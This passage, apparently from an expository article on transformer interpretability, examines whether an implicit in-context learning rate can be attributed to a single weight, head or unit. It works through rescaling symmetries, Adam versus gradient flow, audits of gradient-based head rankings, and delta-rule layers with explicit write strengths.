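With several input directions, the change depends on whether the matrices are merged. At the best split, the penalty on U and M depends on the Frobenius norm of A, while the penalty on four separate matrices depends on the sum of A's singular values. For example, diag(0.8, 0.2) and diag(0.5, 0.5) have Frobenius norms of 0.82 and 0.71, so weight decay on the merged matrices favours equal step sizes. Their singular values both sum to 1, so the penalty on separate matrices is the same for both.

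### Finite steps and Adam

Real optimizers take finite steps, which break the conservation laws. If u and v each take a gradient step of size h, and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to their product, then

u_new² − v_new² = (1 − h²g²)(u² − v²)

With h = 0.01 and g = 1, the difference shrinks by one part in 10,000 per step, a rate that would halve it about every 7,000 steps. On a noise-free loss, g goes to zero as training converges, and the shrinking stops. When each step uses a random batch of tasks, g keeps fluctuating, so the factors continue to approach balance after the predictions have settled.

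Finite steps have the opposite effect on a query matrix with query-key normalization. The scale of W_Q doesn't affect the scores, so the gradient is perpendicular to W_Q. Gradient flow keeps the norm of W_Q constant, but every finite step adds its squared length to the squared norm. W_Q may then be large only because training was long or used a high learning rate.

Adam changes the balance more fundamentally. It divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. In the idealized case where every weight moves at exactly the same speed, and u and v are both positive, they rise and fall together, so u − v stays constant, whereas gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant. Starting from u = 2 and v = 0.1, training towards a product of 1 ends at u = 2.329 and v = 0.429, compared with u = 2.056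 and v = 0.486 under gradient flow.

The idealized Adam equalizes the entries of matrices rather than their norms. In the example with nine inputs and merged matrices, the entry of U and the diagonal entries of M all start near zero and grow at the same speed. The product of U's entry and each diagonal entry of M reaches the learning rate of 2/3 when each entry is 0.816. The norm of M is then three times that of U, whereas gradient flow from a balanced start would have made the two norms equal.

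Von Oswald and colleagues trained with Adam, so the exact laws of gradient flow don't apply to their layers. Their tiny starting weights would still prevent a large imbalance from carrying over from initialization, but they don't guarantee equal norms. The β correction works in either case because it uses the split measured after training, however it arose.

### What one can infer from the split

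Suppose a trained layer has 0.816 in U and on the diagonal of M. Idealized Adam from a near-zero start would produce these values, but so would gradient flow from an unbalanced start in which the squared norm of M exceeds that of U by 5.33, if it reaches the same predictor. The split is therefore evidence about the combination of initialization, parametrization, optimizer and regularization, and we need to know some of these to infer the others.

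For linear attention, the split carries no information about the in-context algorithm beyond what A contains. Rescaling a trained layer from 0.816 and 0.816 to 1.414 and 0.471 changes no prediction on any prompt, but it does affect further training. The gradient with respect to U is proportional to M, and the gradient with respect to M is proportional to U, so the same new data would change the original and rescaled layers' weights, and soon their predictions, by different amounts.

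## Can a single weight, head or unit be said to hold the learning rate?

Some weight in a trained layer will always be unusually large, small or influential. To call that weight the learning rate, a researcher needs a measurement that singles it out, and that still does so when the weights are changed without changing the function the layer computes. The obvious candidates are the weight's size, its gradient, and the effect of changing it.

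The size of a matrix can't show where the learning rate sits, because doubling W_Q and halving W_K can change which matrix is larger without changing any output. The product of their norms stays the same under this rescaling, but other changes of basis can alter it. If W_Q and W_K are both the 2×2 identity, each has a norm of √2, and the product is 2. Changing the basis with G = diag(10, 0.1) gives W_Q = diag(10, 0.1) and W_K = diag(0.1, 10), which raises the product to about 100 but leaves M equal to the identity.

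### Changing one factor at a time

Interventions look more promising because they test cause and effect, but they don't single out one factor in the scalar example. The prediction there is 30 · o · v · k · q. Doubling any one of the four factors doubles the step size and raises the prediction from 1.5 to 3, and setting any one to zero removes the step. Testing only the output matrix would therefore show the effects expected of a learning rate, as would testing only the keys.

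Small additive changes do distinguish the factors. Adding 0.01 to o in the original layer raises the prediction from 1.5 to 1.8, while adding 0.01 to v raises it only to 1.515. The derivative of the prediction with respect to each factor measures this sensitivity. Here it is for the original layer and for the rescaled layer with factors (1, 1, 0.1, 0.5):

| Factor | Original size | Original derivative | Rescaled size | Rescaled derivative |
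|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.05 | 30 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Value | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Key | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 15 |
| Query | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The derivative is largest for the smallest factor, which is the output matrix in one layer and the keys in the other. Multiplying each factor's size by its derivative gives 1.5 in every row of both layers, so by this measure the four factors are equally important.

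Copying weights from another network also fails to locate the learning rate. Suppose a donor layer has the factors (1, 1, 0.1, 1) and so predicts 3, twice as much as the original. Copying its output factor into the original layer gives a prediction of 30, and copying its key factor gives 0.15, so neither copy transfers the donor's step size. If the donor were (0.1, 1, 1, 1), copying the output factor would work, but only because the two layers happened to split their scale in the same way.

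With softmax, changing the score scale a has a different effect from changing the value scale c. In the scalar example, the pair of opposite heads with a = 0.1 and c = 1 outputs 0.298. Doubling c gives 0.596, and doubling a gives 0.583. The difference is clearer at a query of 300, where only doubling c still has much effect. But the output has levelled off there, so the layer isn't taking a gradient step on a linear model and there is no learning rate to locate.

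### Removing a head

Two linear heads that compute the same thing up to scale might have strengths of 0.03 and 0.02. Removing the first then lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 0.6. Strengths of 0.08 and −0.03 would give the same layer, but removing the first head would lower the prediction to −0.9. The share of the learning rate that a head appears to hold therefore depends on how training divided the total between the heads.

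Removing a softmax head can be even more misleading. In the opposite-sign pair above, removing the negative head raises the output from 0.298 to 3.149. This halves the gradient step, but it also stops the heads from cancelling the average target, which is much larger. The experiment shows that the head matters, but the change in output is a poor measure of the step size.

### Single units inside a head

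A head's queries, keys and values are vectors, and researchers sometimes treat each entry as a unit with its own function. The matrices G and H can mix these entries. Giving the head in the scalar example two value units shows what mixing does. Each unit has one weight that reads the target and one output weight that writes to the prediction. A unit's contribution depends on the product of its two weights, and the products for the two units must add up to 0.05.

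| Layer | Reading weights | Output weights | Unit 1 contributes | Unit 2 contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Units swapped | 0, 1 | 0, 0.05 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.035, 0.035 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mixed with H = [1 2; 1 3] | 1, 1 | 0.15, −0.10 | 4.5 | −3 |

All four layers predict 1.5, and their predictions also match on all other prompts. Deleting unit 1 removes the whole step in the original layer and half of it in the rotated layer. In the last layer, it changes the prediction to −3.

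The same thing happens when both units are necessary. Suppose there are two input entries and W_Q and W_K are the identity, so that unit 1 compares the first entries and unit 2 the second. With G = [1 10; 0 1], the two units contribute

[1 10; 0 0] and [0 −10; 0 1]

to M, which still add up to the identity. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves how far this can go. For a product of two full-rank matrices with at least two units between them, the part that deleting a given unit removes can have any norm from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upward, with no upper limit. In the example, the norm was 1 before the mixing and about 10.05 afterwards.

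Kim also proves that the units keep their contributions, up to relabelling, only if the change of basis rescales and reorders the units without mixing them. Under the conditions given earlier, rotary encoding lets G mix only the two entries within a rotated pair. Deleting a whole pair therefore removes the same part of the scores in every equivalent layer, but deleting only one of its entries does not.

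In a frozen linear layer, η/N is constant, so no unit's activation can correlate with the learning rate across prompts. Looking for such a correlation makes sense only if the network computes its step size from the prompt, as in Hagiwara's construction with LayerNorm.

### An audit of gradient rankings

Engineers often use gradients to decide which heads of a trained model matter. They measure how strongly the loss responds to each head's weights and remove the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim tested whether these decisions stay the same when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the model's function unchanged.

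Each audit starts with two copies of a trained model. In one copy, Kim multiplies a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c, or does the same with its value and output weights, using a different c for each head. Kim compares the copies only if their outputs match up to rounding error. The comparison covers their gradients, the resulting rankings, and the decisions based on those rankings. Kim then repeats it with a measurement designed to resist the rescaling.

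The gradients change because a weight that is c times as large needs a proportionally larger change to have the same effect. If a and b are the squared gradient norms of a head's two matrices, the head's combined score after rescaling is

√(a c² + b/c²)

As c varies, the score has a minimum but no maximum, as long as neither gradient is zero. For example, suppose a and b are both 4 in one head and both 1 in another, so the scores are 2.83 and 1.41. Rescaling only the second head, with c = 3, raises its score to 3.02 and reverses the ranking. Kim proves more generally that if the heads can be rescaled independently, rescaling can produce any ranking of their raw gradient scores without changing the function. To get a given ranking, one picks target scores in that order, all above the heads' minimum scores, and solves for each head's c. On one layer of DistilBERT, a small language model, Kim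 used this method to reverse the ranking of all 12 heads without changing the model's predictions.

The main experiment consisted of 66 audits of single layers in language models with 12 heads per layer, trained for tasks such as classifying sentence sentiment. The scales c ranged from 0.125 to 10. In the median audit, only one head was among the three with the largest gradients in both copies. This is close to chance, since two random choices of three heads out of twelve share 0.75 heads on average.

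The disagreement can have large practical effects. In a sentiment classifier based on ELECTRA, Kim removed the 22 of 144 heads with the smallest gradients, once for each copy, and the two selections differed in four heads. The pruned model that lost every head in its final layer scored 50.92%, about the level of guessing. The other kept two of those heads and scored 94.84%, close to the original 95.18%.

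These rescalings were much stronger than the imbalances Kim found in ordinary models. Across eight public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights), the factors needed to give paired matrices equal norms lay between 0.837 and 1.077. Even in the least balanced head, one matrix's norm was only about 43% larger than its partner's. This fits how training from small initial weights tends to keep paired weights balanced.

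Milder rescalings, with c between 0.5 and 2, caused less disagreement. In 324 audits of DistilBERT, the top three heads overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 51% for the strongest rescalings. In a model that detects paraphrases, a mild rescaling changed the selected heads enough to create an accuracy gap of 17.89 percentage points. This range of c is still several times wider than the natural imbalance.

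Another experiment suggests that ordinary models' original weights may be close enough to balanced for some purposes. Kim repeatedly removed the heads with the largest gradients from the paraphrase model. The original and balanced copies both ended at 68.63% accuracy, while the strongly rescaled copy ended at 82.11%. The audits therefore prove that raw gradients don't measure a property of the function, but they don't show that gradient rankings in untouched models are usually misleading. Kim notes that some methods for storing weights with fewer bits first rescale paired matrices, so the risk of misleading rankings is greater after compression.

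Kim's result applies here because claims about where η is located often rely on the same kind of evidence. If any head can rank first by raw gradient, ranking first does not show that a head holds the learning rate. Kim did not measure implicit learning rates, and the audits do not show whether these models have one.

### When a local claim is well defined

Statements about individual weights can still be meaningful. Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, argues that an operation's role in a network depends on what supplies its input and what receives its output, so two networks that compute the same function can still organize the computation differently. No single way of dividing the computation is right for every question, but once we fix a criterion for comparing computations, mathematics determines which ones are equivalent.

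The data format can supply part of that criterion. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, point out that one can rotate a transformer's whole token space if the surrounding weights compensate. In von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, however, the tokens come directly from the data, and the target always occupies the last entry. The part of U that carries targets to the prediction is therefore well defined, although its scale can still move into M. If an engineer also freezes W_Q, W_K and W_V at the values in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, only W_O can set the step size.

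A nonlinearity can make a layer's individual units well defined. Zhao and colleagues list the known changes to common layers that preserve their function. In a feed-forward layer with the ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, one can reorder the units or rescale each by a positive factor, but generally not mix them. With the tanh activation, the only rescaling listed is a change of sign. Deleting a unit in these layers therefore removes the same contribution after any of the listed changes. An attention head has no nonlinearity between its value and output matrices, so its value units are not well defined in this sense.

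We can also identify which weight changed the learning rate, even though the learning rate's location among the weights is arbitrary. Suppose fine-tuning changes a layer's factors from (0.05, 1, 1, 1) to (0.1, 1, 1, 1). The learning rate has doubled because W_O doubled. If we apply the same rescaling to the layer before and after fine-tuning, for instance to get (1, 1, 0.1, 0.5) and (2, 1, 0.1, 0.5), W_O still accounts for the whole change.

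A declared convention, such as balancing, also makes the size of each factor well defined, but which factor appears to hold the learning rate then depends on the convention. Balancing gives paired matrices equal norms, whereas von Oswald and colleagues' correction leaves all the remaining scale in U.

### An architecture with an explicit rate

Some architectures compute a step size as a separate number. Delta-rule layers are a variant of linear attention that stores values in a memory matrix S, which changes with every token:

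S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ

S_{t−1} k_t is what the memory returns for the key k_t before the update, so the bracket contains the error. The update is exactly one gradient step from S_{t−1} on the loss ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², with learning rate β_t. The following derivation doesn't come from a paper. It assumes that every key has length 1 and that a query can read the memory without writing to it.

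Applying the new memory to the same key gives

S_t k_t = (1 − β_t) S_{t−1} k_t + β_t v_t

because k_t · k_t = 1. The write strength β_t therefore also sets how much of the old content under that key the layer erases. With β_t = 0.25, the layer keeps three quarters of the old value and adds a quarter of the new one. With β_t = 1, it replaces the old value completely.

Because of this double role, scaling β_t up and the values down by the same factor changes the result. Suppose the memory holds 1 under some key, and a token with β = 0.5 and value 8 writes to it, giving 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 8 = 4.5. Doubling β and halving the value still writes 4 but erases all of the old content, so the result is 4. In linear attention with a write strength but no erasure, the result would be 5 in both cases, and β would be as arbitrary as the other factors.

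Multiplying all the values by a constant and dividing W_O by it still preserves the function, as does rotating the queries and keys together, but neither changes β_t. We can even recover β_t from outputs of unknown scale. Let tokens A and B have the same key, and record the output after A alone, after B alone, and after A followed by B. Then

1 − β_B = (output after A and B − output after B) / output after A

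provided the output after A is not zero. In the example, A leaves 1 in memory, B alone would leave 4, and the sequence leaves 4.5, so β_B = 0.5. Doubling the readout turns these numbers into 2, 8 and 9, which give the same answer. If several heads contribute to the output, one needs to isolate the head first.

This works only if the keys have a fixed length. Otherwise, one could make them c times as long, divide β_t by c² and multiply the queries by c. The memory would be 1/c times as large, but every output would stay the same. The fraction erased, β_t‖k_t‖², would also stay the same, even though β_t had changed.

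The scalar example shows how β_t relates to the learning rate in regression. For one-entry inputs of 1 and 2, both normalized keys equal 1. If the values are the targets, 2 and 4, the same key is paired with two different values. Dividing each target by its input's length makes both values 2. With β = 0.5, the memory goes from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, and multiplying by the unnormalized query 3 gives 4.5. Each update halves the remaining error. For the original inputs, each update is a gradient step with a learning rate of β/‖x_t‖², which differs between the two examples even though β is the same.

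Even in this architecture, the learning rate is an activation rather than a weight. A common design computes β_t as σ(w · e_t), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. A token entry of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give β = σ(1) = 0.73, and so do an entry of 4 and a weight of 0.25. The unit with the value β_t can be said to hold the rate for that write, but the size of w depends on the scale of the tokens.

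### Measurements that survive rescaling

Where the architecture has no explicit rate, researchers can choose a measurement that doesn't depend on arbitrary scale. François and Ravera propose describing each head by its merged products, W_Qᵀ W_K (the transpose of M) and W_O W_V, and developing training methods that act on these directly. They haven't tested the proposal experimentally. They also allow less query–key freedom than the account above, because they apply the same matrix to queries and keys, which works only for rotations and reflections, but the merged products are the same under either account.

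Balancing keeps the matrices separate and rescales each pair until the two norms are equal. In all of Kim's audits of attention heads, the balanced copies led to identical selections. But balancing doesn't ensure that a selection is good, and it can't correct for mixed units, because two equivalent layers can both be balanced and still use different bases.

Kim's simplest invariant score multiplies the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient. This corresponds to size times derivative in the scalar example, where all four factors scored 1.5. A more elaborate score measures how strongly the loss responds to rank-preserving changes to the merged product. It stays the same under every invertible change of basis, but it applies only to the whole product, not to individual units.

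Estimates from behaviour avoid the weights altogether. For a single linear layer that takes a gradient step from zero, the prediction is (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x). Raising one target y_i by a small amount therefore changes the prediction with a slope of (η/N)(x_i · x), so

η = N · slope / (x_i · x)

In the scalar example, raising the first target from 2 to 3 raises the prediction by 0.15, and raising the second from 4 to 5 raises it by 0.3. Both changes give η = 0.1. If different examples or prompts give different values, a single learning rate does not describe the layer. When the inputs have several entries, we can recover the step matrix A from the slopes of the prediction with respect to the targets.

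In other architectures, the slope may not equal a single layer's step size. For two layers that each take a step of 0.1, the estimate on these examples is 0.175, which describes the combined effect of both steps on this prompt. With RMSNorm before the attention layer, the slope can have the wrong sign, because raising the target of (1, 2) also increases the token's root mean square, which shrinks the whole contribution. The estimate from that example is −0.011, although the layer's step size for it is +0.019.

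| Measurement | What it is invariant to | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Merged products M and U | every change of basis within a pair of matrices | the split between M and U in linear attention |
| Balanced weights | rescaling within a pair | which unit matters, if units can mix |
| Weight norm times gradient norm | rescaling within a pair | which unit matters, if units can mix |
| Kim's score for the merged product | every change of basis within a pair | the role of single units |
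| Effect of removing a whole head | every change of basis inside the head | each head's share, if linear heads can trade |
| Slope against the targets | every function-preserving change | where in the network the rate is |

### Checking a claim about one unit

Kim ends with a checklist for gradient-based measurements. With a few additions for learning rates, it becomes a test for claims of the form "this unit encodes the learning rate":

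1. Define the learning rate, including the loss, the units of the inputs and whether the loss is a sum or an average. Use the slopes, or another behavioural test suited to the architecture, to check that one rate describes the predictions.
2. List the architecture's function-preserving changes, including those that mix units. Prove on paper that each one is exact. Rotary encoding, shared keys, softmax and normalization all shorten the list.
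3. Apply each change to a copy of the network and confirm that the outputs agree up to rounding error. For rescalings, Kim recommends factors from 0.5 to 2, then from 0.25 to 4 and from 0.125 to 10.
4. Repeat the original measurement on the copy. If it now points to another unit, either drop the claim or state the convention on which it depends. Kim regards a change under the mildest rescaling as a reason to balance the weights first or use an invariant score.
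5. Intervene on the other factors in the same path. If doubling any of them has the same effect on the predictions, the unit has no special claim to the learning rate.
6. If the claim survives, test new prompts with other inputs, targets and numbers of examples. Changing the unit should alter the step size in the predicted way and leave the rest of the computation alone.

The 0.05 entry in von Oswald and colleagues' output matrix passes the first step for prompts of a fixed length, but it fails the fourth because an exchange with s = 20 turns it into 1. In a delta-rule layer with unit-length keys, β_t passes the fourth step under the changes considered above. It also passes the fifth, because doubling the values doubles what the layer writes without changing the fraction it erases.
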